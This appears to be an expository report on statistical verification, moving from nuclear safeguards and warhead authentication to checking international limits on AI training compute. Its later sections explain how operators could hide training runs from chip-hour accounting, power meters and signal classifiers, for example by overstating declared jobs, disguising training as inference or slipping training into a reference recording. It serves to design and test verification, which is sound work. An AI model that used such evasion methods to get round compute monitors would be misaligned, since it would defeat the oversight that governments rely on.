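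| Threshold | Genuine object rejected | Depleted uranium accepted | Better fake accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 2.3% | 0.002% | 14% |
| 3 standard errors | 0.13% | 0.09% | 47% |
| 3 standard errors, four times the measuring time | 0.13% | almost 0 | 0.09% |

Either threshold works well against the depleted uranium. Against the better fake, the higher threshold protects the host from most false rejections but more than triples the probability of missing the fake. The host therefore has reason to prefer the higher threshold and the inspector the lower one, unless they agree to measure for longer.

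The host also has to trust the equipment, because the inspector could have hidden a recording device in it. As one safeguard, the inspector can supply *n* copies and the host can take apart all but two, chosen at random. If the inspector has tampered with two copies, the probability that both survive is 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or one in 45 for ten copies.

The experiment did not closely resemble a real inspection. The objects were much simpler than warheads, and Kowitt and colleagues did not test fakes with a different shape. The neutron source's output was unstable, so the comparison uses only the two days when it was stable. A match also proves nothing unless the reference is genuine, which the inspector might establish by taking the reference from a randomly chosen deployed weapon. No state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of another's nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement.

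### From an alarm to a violation

An alarm means that a test statistic has crossed its threshold. To find that the declarant falsified its declaration, inspectors must also rule out innocent explanations. For a legal finding of violation, someone with the authority to make it must also decide that the state broke its obligations.

The IAEA has separate terms for these stages. A "discrepancy" is an inconsistency within the operator's records, or between them and the state's reports or the inspectors' observations. The agency tells the state about discrepancies, usually within 60 days of the inspection, and tries to resolve them. If the operator can't explain one, the agency may determine that declared material is missing. It classifies a significant difference in a material balance as a possible "anomaly", but it does the same when a state denies inspectors access, which involves no statistics.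 "Non-compliance" means that the state has violated its safeguards agreement. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 because of undeclared nuclear activities, not because of a statistical test on declared material.

A discrepancy can also have an innocent explanation. In January 2003, the IAEA confirmed that the Tokai reprocessing plant in Japan had measured its nuclear material incorrectly. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency expected the corrected amounts to agree with its own data and remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

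Sometimes the facts are clear and the dispute is about what the treaty's words mean. O'Neill classifies six of the Reagan administration's accusations against the Soviet Union as mainly about facts, such as the size of underground nuclear tests, and two as mainly about meaning. One of those two turned on whether Soviet encryption of missile test data "impedes" verification, and measuring exactly how much the Soviets encrypted would not have settled it.

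Before making an accusation, the inspector has to judge how likely it is that the declarant is guilty. In terms of odds, O'Neill's formula is

odds of guilt after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

In the small plant, σ is 3 kg and α is 1%, so the inspector raises an alarm if MUF exceeds 7 kg. Suppose that one balance in 1,000 follows a theft of 8 kg and the others are honest. Out of 100,000 balances, 100 follow a theft, and the test detects 63 of these. The other 99,900 produce 999 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is due to theft is therefore 63/(63 + 999), or about 6%, even though only 1% of honest balances trigger an alarm.

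The inspector can do better by using the actual value of MUF. O'Neill criticises speaking as if verification either "detects" a violation or does not, when evidence comes in degrees. The following table gives the probability of guilt for three values of MUF and three prior probabilities that the operator has removed 8 kg.

| MUF | Prior of 0.1% | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 kg | 1.4% | 13% | 62% |
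| 9 kg | 8% | 46% | 90% |
| 12 kg | 55% | 93% | 99% |

Two governments with different priors could see the same MUF of 9 kg and reasonably put the probability of guilt at 8% and 90%. O'Neill does not regard this difference as prejudice, since a prior can reflect real experience of a state's aims and politics. But it means the measurement alone can't settle an argument between them.

The decision to accuse also depends on the consequences. With the inspector's losses from the earlier examples (1 for a missed violation, 0.5 for a detected one and 0.1 for a false alarm), accusing is worthwhile if the probability of guilt is above one in six. With a prior of 1% or less, a MUF of 7 kg doesn't raise the probability that high, but it would justify measuring again. With a prior of 0.1%, a second alarm from measurements with independent errors would raise the probability of guilt from 6% after the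 first alarm to 80%.

A clean result applies only to the material and facilities under safeguards. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that the nuclear material and facilities to which it had applied safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan "remained in peaceful activities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. All three countries also have nuclear weapons programmes outside safeguards, which the conclusion does not cover.

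### Do the tests presume guilt?

A state that has signed a treaty in good faith may resent an inspector who calculates how it would best cheat. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that a scheme makes honesty the best course without working out what cheating would gain. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011), which is about how to divide inspections among states, justifies a formal, quantified approach by the emphasis on objectivity in the original conception of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

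A calculation based on the amount of plutonium in a plant seems a good answer to the charge of prejudice because, unlike an official's impression of which governments are trustworthy, it treats all states alike. The IAEA likewise works out the technical routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb, but does not judge whether the state intends to use them.

The inspector assumes the declaration is honest unless the data would be unlikely if it were. After an alarm, however, the operator has to explain the difference between the declared and measured quantities, and an honest operator may have no explanation if the difference arose from random measurement error.

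Impartiality is also hard to reconcile with the Bayesian calculation. An agency that gave one state a prior of 0.1% and another 10% would interpret their alarms more sensibly if the priors were right, but it would be treating the states unequally on the basis of a political judgement. The IAEA adapts its inspections to each state using a fixed list of six factors, which includes the state's nuclear facilities and its cooperation with inspectors but not its intentions. The agency says that it assesses these factors objectively.

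### How much verification is enough

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious events. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Inspections also gave the other side opportunities for spying. The two countries disagreed on other points too, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

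An invented example shows what statistics could have contributed. Suppose there are 60 suspicious events a year and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose events at random and always recognise a test on site, three inspections will find at least one test 23% of the time, and seven will do so 47% of the time. By the earlier condition, three inspections would deter testing if the gain from the tests is less than 30% of the penalty for being caught, and seven would deter it if the gain is less than 90% of the penalty. If better seismometers cut the number of suspicious events to 20, including the five tests, three inspections would find at least one test 60% of the time.

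A negotiator could calculate the value of four more inspections, and might find that better seismometers were worth more. But the calculation requires an estimate of how much the other government would gain from secret tests and how much it would fear getting caught. The negotiator would still have to decide how to weigh a missed test against the risk of spying, or against having no treaty.

Politicians can exploit the remaining uncertainty. Daley takes the example of cavity decoupling from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. In this method, a state muffles a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a test would leave. Opponents of a test ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and insist that any remaining possibility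 of evasion was unacceptable. Supporters could stress the difficulty of the method and the consequences of being caught.

The official American standard for verification also changed without any change in the statistics. According to O'Neill, the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations wanted enough verification to detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond. The Reagan administration wanted little uncertainty and also asked for strict compliance with every provision. O'Neill prefers the older standard because it concerns the consequences of cheating.

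A stricter standard can also make agreement harder. Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Critics on the other side then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying. The detector that counts neutrons in only two time windows is meant to slow this cycle by giving the inspector very little information beyond the answer.

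Joint technical work before the political negotiations can reduce what the parties disagree about. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley recommends similar joint tests for AI agreements, but with much shorter cycles, because the technology would change too much in 20 years.

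## Checking the total of declared AI computation

Several proposed agreements on AI would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. As with plutonium, an operator would declare a quantity and an inspector would check it. Here the quantity is the number of arithmetic operations that a set of chips performs. AI models need huge numbers of these operations both for training, which sets the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and for inference, in which the finished model responds to users.

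### Why operators would declare chips and computation

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes some of the strictest limits on AI training. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². For comparison, the paper estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), three other proposals set the prohibition higher, one at 10²⁵ operations and two at 10²⁷. The two that set it at 10²⁷ would also require a licence above 10²⁵.

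The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order required reports above 10²⁶ until it was revoked in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both relied on operators' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

A model's abilities depend on data and algorithms as well as computation, but data and algorithms fit on a small disk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) regards computation as easier to account for because it needs specialised chips, usually thousands of them in large buildings. An inspector would have to establish that the declared work was as described, that the known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no data centres were hidden.

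Checks on declared chips cannot find a hidden data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find a data centre with the equivalent of about 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips if nobody tries to conceal it. The cooling equipment of a 1,000-chip data centre looks like that of a hospital or hotel. Yet 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak rate would perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Scher and colleagues therefore propose tracking new chips from the factory and prohibiting groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at their peak rate to perform 10²⁴ operations.

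### A balance of chip-hours

Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting for chips that the inspector knows about. The inspector estimates how much computation the chips performed, or could have performed, and checks that the declared work accounts for nearly all of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an operator who keeps a register of what each chip did and uses it to show that too few chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour) are left over for a violation.

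Checking the total of declared AI computation resembles a nuclear material balance, with the chips' capacity as the book inventory and the declared work as the amount found. An inspector can still measure plutonium at the end of the quarter, but neither an idle chip-hour nor a secretly used one leaves any material to measure, so the inspector has to collect evidence while the chips are running.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the basic formula, which it applies to the customers of cloud companies:

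operations = peak rate × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that the chips achieve. The NVIDIA A100, a chip from 2020, has a peak rate of 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Over 90 days, 10,000 A100s provide 21.6 million chip-hours and could perform at most 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

The inspector can count chip-hours fairly easily, for example with electricity meters and cameras. Utilisation is much harder to establish. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the skill of the programmers. In the first of their three methods, the inspector assumes that the operator worked efficiently and calculates

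chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation).

Suppose the operator of the 10,000 chips kept them busy for the whole 90 days and declares 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 40% of the peak. An inspector who assumes a utilisation of 40% can account for every chip-hour. But if the operator really achieved 50%, the declared work took only 17.3 million chip-hours, and the other 4.3 million could have performed 2.4 × 10²⁴ undeclared operations. An inspector who assumes 50% would detect this gap, but would also find 4.3 million chip-hours unaccounted for if an honest operator had achieved only 40%.

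Assuming a higher utilisation therefore gives more false alarms and fewer misses. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side could help honest operators reach the assumed utilisation, perhaps for a fee, since the operators would save money. This would give a rival technical assistance, but most large training runs already achieve about half the peak rate, which limits the rival's potential gain.

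Their second method estimates the number of operations from the chips' power consumption. The estimate includes operations that the model doesn't strictly need, because training programs often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can be faster than fetching them from memory. If an operator declares 9 × 10²⁴ necessary operations and says that recalculation added a third, the inspector would expect a total of 12 × 10²⁴. An operator who had recalculated nothing could use this claim to hide 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The inspector could refuse to allow for recalculation, but honest operators would then have to train their models less efficiently. The method suits inference better, because inference normally involves no such recalculation.

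The third method compares each chip's activity with the pattern expected from the declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) similarly uses electric current to recognise training.

Having the chips count their own operations would be simpler. H100s already have counters that do this, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a determined cheat, because they are meant for finding faults and the operator can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari says tamper-resistant counters need research, and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be in enough chips.

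### Re-running part of the declared work

An operator can also hide secret work by overstating how much computation its declared jobs used, just as a plant can overstate its closing inventory, so the inspector has to check the declared jobs too. Repeating all the work would take as many chips as the operator has, so Baker and colleagues propose re-running a random part of it on a computer cluster that both sides trust. For training, the inspector would start from one saved copy of the model, run the declared data through the declared program, and compare the result with the next saved copy. For inference, the inspector would run a sample of users' requests through the model again.

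This is attribute sampling, with pieces of work in place of containers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the usual formula. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* at random, the detection probability is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks give the inspector a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. If every record covers the same amount of computation, 0.1% of the 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations in the example is about 10²², the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. To hide a run of 10²⁴ operations, the operator would have to falsify more than 10% of the records, and 28 checks would then give a 95% chance of detection.

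The operator must not be able to change its records after learning which ones the inspector will check. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues propose attaching a device to every cable into and out of the data centre. The device would record a hash (a short code calculated from the data) of everything that passed. When the inspector later asks for the data behind a particular hash, only the original data will match it.

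These probabilities assume that every false record fails the check and every true one passes. A true record can fail because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Baker and colleagues think operators can avoid such failures for inference with little overhead by using whole-number arithmetic and recording every random choice. Otherwise, the inspector needs a tolerance, as with plutonium measurements.

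*DiFR* (2025), a study of checking inference despite such variation, finds that relatively small samples are enough to detect a systematic fault, because it affects all the outputs. Such a fault corresponds to a declarant altering every item in a class. The study also warns that a provider could cheat selectively if the checks cover only one kind of request.

More seriously, a false record may pass. Re-running a job shows that the declared program gives the declared result, but the operator may have got the same result with fewer operations than it declared. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for near-duplicate jobs, examining programs for unnecessary steps and asking for intermediate results as well as final ones. They consider unnecessary steps the hardest of these problems. They also note that a record of training may be false only at a few points, which a random sample would probably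 miss. A test that takes little computation and covers every segment would work better there than a thorough test of a few.

Re-running declared work cannot reveal a job that the operator did not declare. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes sampling chips to find such jobs. Each chip would save a trace of the weights in its memory at random times, and inspectors would physically examine some chips to check that every trace belonged to a declared run. A sampled chip reveals a secret run if the run used that chip and the chip saved a trace while it did. If the probability of this is *q* for each sample, the inspector needs about ln(1 − *P*)/ln(1 − *q*) samples over the length of the run to detect it with probability *P*.

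Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s that each save a trace every ten days on average, and the treaty limit is 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. A year-long run of twice that size would spend its second half above the limit, and that half would take the equivalent of about 4,000 chips running all year. By Shavit's formula, 60 inspections a year give a 90% chance of detecting the run. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, the same chance would require about 7,600 inspections, because so few of the chips would hold evidence.

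### What a power meter cannot exclude

An inspector can use a power meter on the supply cable without trusting the chip. Baker and colleagues hoped that, for a known type of work, an inspector could convert energy into operations with only a small error. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examine what happens when the operator tries to deceive the inspector. They assume that the meter is perfect, that the declared work really ran and that the inspector has confirmed the work's number format (how the chip represents each number).

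Let *K* be the number of operations the chip could perform in the period at its peak rate in the declared format, and let *h* be the declared work as a fraction of *K*. A declared operation uses between *r*₁ and *r*₂ joules, depending on things the operator controls, such as the data and the voltage. A hidden operation uses at least *c* joules. The chip also uses some energy that doesn't depend on its work, and the inspector knows this overhead only to within a range of *w* joules.

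An honest operator could use as much as *r*₂*hK* joules plus the highest possible overhead, so the inspector can't raise an alarm below that total. A dishonest operator can do the declared work at *r*₁ joules per operation and keep the overhead at its minimum. This saves (*r*₂ − *r*₁)*hK* + *w* joules, which it can spend on hidden operations at *c* joules each. As a fraction of *K*, the hidden computation can therefore be no more than

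energy limit = *h*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)/*c* + *w*/(*cK*).

The hidden work also has to fit on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a fraction *h* of the time. In the remaining time, the operator may use a simpler number format in which the chip is *g* times as fast, so

capacity limit = *g*(1 − *h*).

The largest hidden computation that the meter can't exclude is the smaller of these two limits. More declared work provides more cover but leaves less time, so the energy limit rises with *h* and the capacity limit falls. The worst case for the inspector is where they meet. Writing *s* for (*r*₂ − *r*₁)/*c* and *v* for *w*/(*cK*), the hidden-compute bound is

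B = *g*(*s* + *v*)/(*s* + *g*).

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on A100s. A 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and they put the minimum for a hidden operation at 0.51 picojoules, so *s* is 2.14. The overhead varied by 41 watts, including an allowance for meter error. Hidden work at the chip's 16-bit peak rate would use 159 watts, so *v* is 0.26. The A100 is twice as fast with 8-bit whole numbers, so *g* is 2. These figures give B = 1.16, at *h* = 0.42.

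If the bound is above 1, the meter can't rule out a number of hidden operations larger than the chip could perform in the whole period in the declared format. When the declared work takes up at least 42% of capacity, the meter rules out nothing beyond what the chip's limited spare time already rules out.

This worst case may be unattainable, because it combines the lowest overhead with the declared and hidden work that use the least energy. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tried to evade the test. They compared an honest run with one that did the same declared work using less energy and spent the savings on hidden work. The second run passed if its energy use was less than three standard deviations above the honest average. The largest hidden load that passed was 41% of the chip's capacity, with declared work at 22%. The formula allows 72% at that level of declared work, so the true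 limit there is between 41% and 72%.

The worst case could also be too low. Kimpson and colleagues used a computing service that did not let them control the chip's clock speed, which affects its voltage. An operator who can change the clock speed may be able to vary the energy per operation more widely than they measured.

The bound falls if the inspector knows more. The next table adds one condition at a time, and its last column multiplies B by the 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations that 10,000 A100s could perform in 90 days.

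| What the inspector knows or assumes | B | Hidden operations |
|---|---|---|
| power and the declared number format | 1.16 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| also the energy per declared operation, from re-running the work | 0.34 | 8.2 × 10²⁴ |
| also that hidden work costs at least as much as a measured language-model workload | 0.071 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| also that the overhead is that of a chip in use | 0.059 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

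The second row makes the biggest difference, but it depends on knowing the clock speed at which the operator ran the work. Without that, B stays at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no suitable method is ready for use. They also assumed, without measuring it, that the energy per operation on the inspector's hardware would be within 0.05 picojoules of the operator's. The third row uses the energy measured when running parts of one real language model, and other useful work might use less.

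### From one chip to a treaty limit

Even under the strictest conditions, the meter could miss 1.4 × 10²⁴ hidden operations, more than four times the computation used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Scher and colleagues would monitor training at 10²² operations and prohibit it at 10²⁴. Hidden work at this rate would reach the first threshold in 15 hours and the second in nine weeks. The meter could rule out a secret run of 10²⁵ operations on these chips, but not with only the first row's information. The 0.41 that Kimpson and colleagues achieved also corresponds to about 10²⁵ operations.

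Scaling up from one chip to 10,000 is an extrapolation. Three more A100s gave energy figures within 2–3% of the first, but Kimpson and colleagues offer no bound for a whole data centre, where chips share power and cooling and the operator decides how to divide the work among them. But the comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because the bound counts 8-bit operations at the chip's full speed, and they don't consider 8-bit whole numbers a practical way to train a frontier model. If the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, B falls from 1.16 to 0.66 in the first row and from 0.34 to 0.23 in the second.

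The operator chooses how the chips work, and can use the least energy per operation on every chip every day. The hidden amount of computation then grows in proportion to the number of chips and days. If the energy per operation instead varied at random by 5% from one chip and day to the next, the variations would mostly cancel, and the error in the total over 900,000 chip-days would be only about 0.005%. A systematic error in a scale doesn't average out either, but the inspector can reduce it by calibration. Studying the chip more carefully would show the inspector how much freedom the operator has, but wouldn't reduce that freedom.

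B is therefore a different kind of quantity from a miss probability. If the inspector raises an alarm only above the highest honest energy use, α is zero, but a cheating operator who stays below that level is never caught, so β is 1. With a lower threshold, the inspector would catch some cheats but also accuse honest operators whose work happened to use a lot of energy.

### An example with three classes of jobs

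When errors are random, more checks help, and the inspector can use the *D* statistic, which scales the sampled differences up to the whole declaration. The following example is invented. Over 90 days, an operator declares 20 training jobs, 200 batches of inference and 50 non-AI jobs such as physics simulations, and states how many operations each one used. The inspector can check any job by re-running parts of it. Each check takes the same amount of work, and the inspector can do 30. As before, *N* is the number of items in a class and σ is the standard deviation of one difference, here in units of 10²² operations.

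| Class | *N* | σ | *N*σ | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| training | 20 | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| inference | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 14 |
| non-AI | 50 | 2 | 100 | 13 |

The best division makes the number of checks in each class proportional to *N*σ. The values of *N*σ add up to 220, so the standard deviation of *D* is 220/√30, or about 40 units. With α at 5%, the inspector raises an alarm if *D* exceeds 66 units. The total overstatement that it can detect with 90% probability is

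(1.645 + 1.282) × 40.2 = 118 units,

or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. This is close to the power meter's 1.4 × 10²⁴, but only because of the errors chosen for the example.

Only three of the 30 checks are of training jobs, although the treaty limits training. The operator can hide a secret training run by overstating any kind of job, and would do best to put 91% of the overstatement into inference and non-AI work, where the total is harder to verify.

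The inspector would need 42 checks to detect 10²⁴ operations with the same probability. Even checking all 270 jobs would reduce the detectable amount only to 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which is 48 times the monitoring limit of 10²².

Several of the assumptions may fail. For example, if each class also has a systematic error half as large as its random error, the probability of detecting 1.2 × 10²⁴ falls from 90% to 42%, and the detectable amount rises to 2.4 × 10²⁴. Even if the inspector checks every job, the detectable amount is still 2.1 × 10²⁴.

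The calculation also assumes that the operator overstates all the jobs in a class equally. If the operator could put the whole 1.2 × 10²⁴ into one non-AI job, the inspector would have only a 26% chance of drawing that job, and no test with the same α and sample could detect the falsification more than about 30% of the time. The inspector should therefore treat the largest declared jobs as a separate class and check all of them.

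The *D* statistic also cannot detect unnecessary operations that the operator declared but never performed. The inspector's re-run would include them, so the declared and measured values would agree.

Non-AI jobs are especially hard to check because they vary so much that the inspector may need a new method for each kind. One option Baker and colleagues list is to require operators to run these jobs on ordinary processors instead. In the example, this would leave only the training and inference jobs to check, and the same 30 checks could then detect as few as 6.4 × 10²³ operations, a little over half the original amount.

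## Checking whether AI chips do the kind of work declared

A treaty that limits AI training would probably still allow inference, so an operator could declare that its chips only answer users' requests. The hidden-compute bound of Kimpson and colleagues covers how much computation a chip could have done, but not what kind. To check the kind, the inspector can test the declared type of work as a hypothesis, using the chip's electrical signal as data.

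The signal helps distinguish training from inference because training has stages that inference lacks. A chip runs data forward through the model to answer a request. During training, it also works backwards to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The speed of the chip's memory limits the update, so the chip briefly draws less current.

### Learning from forbidden work or from declared work

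The inspector can collect recordings of permitted and forbidden work and use them to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a graphics processing unit (GPU) used for AI. They made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy for models it had not seen.

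They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It recognised three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the remaining one only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the dip in current during a weight update raised this to at least 98%.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a classifier that uses nine readings GPUs already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use, sampled once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, the classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. When it had not learned from examples of the hardest disguises, it detected 43–87% of the training runs that used them.

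As with the H100's operation counters, a dishonest operator could replace the GPU's own readings with ones from honest work. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, found a similar problem with records of small training runs. In every statistical test they tried, fabricated records that replayed genuine statistics looked no more suspicious than honest ones, and only re-running random segments exposed them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their results hold only if the readings are tamper-resistant. An inspector who uses their own probe avoids this problem but needs physical access to the chips.

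A classifier that estimates the probability of training in effect estimates a likelihood ratio *L*. If a share π of the examples are of training, the probability that a new signal comes from training is π*L*/(π*L* + 1 − π), which rises with *L*. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a perfect classifier would therefore be the best test against the mixture of training that the inspector collected. The operator can disguise training in ways that mixture doesn't include, and these unfamiliar disguises can escape detection much more often than familiar ones.

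Scher and Thiergart suggested using recordings of declared work instead. Inspectors would get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chips were doing permitted work, and record the signal. Afterwards they would only check that the signal stayed close to the recordings. According to *ShadowScope* (2025), hardware-security researchers already use a similar method to protect GPUs, comparing a program's behaviour with a reference from runs known to be good.

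This signature check needs no examples of forbidden work. But because it has no alternative hypothesis, the lemma can't identify a best test, and an alarm means only that the work was unlike the work declared. Secretly simulating the weather could set off the alarm as easily as secretly training a model.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a check for declared training that was fitted only to training runs of Llama language models. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close to the Llama runs, while inference and the training of an image-recognition model were further away. Training of BERT, an older language model, was nearer the check's cutoff.

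### Measurements on one GPU

In November 2026, Kimpson reported the first known test of a signature check that uses signals measured outside the chip. A probe recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The declared work was inference with a small language model, both reading prompts and generating text, along with idle time. Other recordings contained non-AI work, undisguised training, and training hidden in five ways.

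The check divides the current into five-second windows and describes each by 25 numbers, such as how much of the variation falls in a given frequency range. An isolation forest, a set of decision trees, then scores each window. Each tree randomly splits the reference windows, which all come from declared work, until they are separated. A new window that ends up alone after only a few splits is unusual and gets a high score.

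Kimpson set the threshold at the 95% quantile of scores from a separate set of 340 declared windows, half of them idle and half generating text, so 5% of these windows were above it. This works even if the scores aren't normally distributed, but new windows will exceed the threshold 5% of the time only if they resemble the calibration windows. On the test day, the check flagged only 0.6% of text generation and 0.1% of idle time. The idle windows used for calibration had been unusual, with 9% of them above the threshold.

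The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of hidden training for each of the five disguises. The next table compares the check with three classifiers whose thresholds were set in the same way. The table's third column shows results for the hidden run that most resembled declared work.

| Detector | Learned from | Hidden run flagged | Honest text generation flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| signature check | declared work | 100% | 0.6% |
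| classifier | declared work, training, other disguises, non-AI work | 100% | 1.5% |
| classifier without disguises | declared work, training, non-AI work | 100% | 5.3% |
| copy of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier | separate recordings made to their design | 0.6% | 0% |

The first two classifiers were trained on the declared work on the same GPU. An inspector who trained a classifier elsewhere could not do this. The copy, which had no such training, missed the hidden run and flagged all the honest prompt reading. Kimpson doesn't rank the two approaches on this result, because the recordings also differed in other ways.

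To imitate continuous monitoring, Kimpson moved the window forward one second at a time and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows were flagged. The test day included 188 complete episodes of training hidden in declared inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds. If the episodes were independent, we could be 95% confident that the true detection probability is above 98%, but they all used the same disguise.

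The lowest score in the hardest hidden run was 0.658, only slightly above the threshold of 0.629. Kimpson resampled the calibration data to estimate the uncertainty in the threshold, and the upper end of the range was 0.641. The disguises were not adapted to defeat this check, and they did not include the one that the earlier classifiers had handled worst.

### From one GPU to 100,000

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, and no inspectorate could investigate them all. The true figure might be very different, because this estimate rests on a single event and the GPU was idle for most of the time. The next table gives 95% upper limits, assuming that false alarms occur independently at a constant rate.

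| Declared work | Hours | False alarms | Per hour for 100,000 GPUs | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| generating text | 0.475 | 0 | 0 | 630,000 |
| idle | 8.35 | 1 | 12,000 | 57,000 |
| both | 8.8 | 1 | 11,000 | 54,000 |

The first row matters most for a data centre that is busy serving users, and it is based on less than half an hour of data.

A stricter threshold would help, but the inspector needs a lot of data to set one. In a day, 100,000 GPUs produce 1.7 billion separate five-second windows, so to get only one false flag a day, the inspector needs a threshold that one honest window in 1.7 billion exceeds. Kimpson's 340 calibration windows are too few to set it. Even if the threshold were just above the highest score among them, a new honest window would exceed it about one time in 341, because each of the 341 windows is equally likely to have the highest score. The inspector would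 need something like 1.7 billion calibration windows, which is a whole day of recordings from every GPU, and would have to know that all of them were honest.

Requiring several flags before an alarm reduces the need for such an extreme threshold. If 0.6% of honest windows were flagged independently, the chance of at least three flags in five windows would be about 10 × 0.006³, or two in a million. But Kimpson's consecutive windows overlap by four seconds, so one brief disturbance can flag several of them. The monitor still found all 188 episodes when an alarm required five flags in a row, so the rule could be stricter.

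The inspector could also pool the evidence from many chips, because a large training run uses many. On the idle GPU, the monitor was in alarm for no more than about 0.1% of the time. If chips serving users were in alarm equally rarely, about 100 of the 100,000 would be in alarm at any moment. If the errors were independent, this number would have a standard deviation of 10. An inspector who acted only when more than 160 chips were in alarm at once would get a false alarm less than once a year, even when checking every second. A hidden run on 100 chips would usually bring the total to about 200. At the rate assumed earlier for H100s, those 100 chips would take nearly ten months to perform 10²⁴ operations.

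This pooling fails if honest chips start to look unusual together, for example after a software update. If the update triggered alarms on even 1% of them, the count would rise to 1,000. Kimpson's recordings suggest that such shifts are a danger. In one trial, a short reference recorded on a single day flagged 29% of the text generation from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of its own run. Adding more chips doesn't remove an error that they share, as with a systematic error in plutonium measurements. The inspector would need references from many days, and would have to record new ones after each major software change.

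### When the reference recording is wrong

A signature check depends on the reference, which the inspector has to record on chips that the operator controls. Kimpson distinguishes between loud and silent failures. A loud failure occurs if the inspector records only text generation and forgets idle time. The monitor is then in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip is idle, which makes it useless, but the inspector can see that something is wrong.

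The failure is silent if the reference contains training. Suppose the inspector has *n* honest calibration windows and another *k* windows of training get in among them, all with higher scores. The threshold lies below the highest α(*n* + *k*) scores. It therefore reaches the training scores when *k* is at least α(*n* + *k*), or

*k* ≥ α*n*/(1 − α).

For *n* = 340 and α = 5%, this gives 17.9. Kimpson found that 18 windows, or 90 seconds of training, were indeed enough to cut detection of the hardest hidden run from 100% to zero. The monitor also flagged honest work less often than before, so the inspector would have had no warning.

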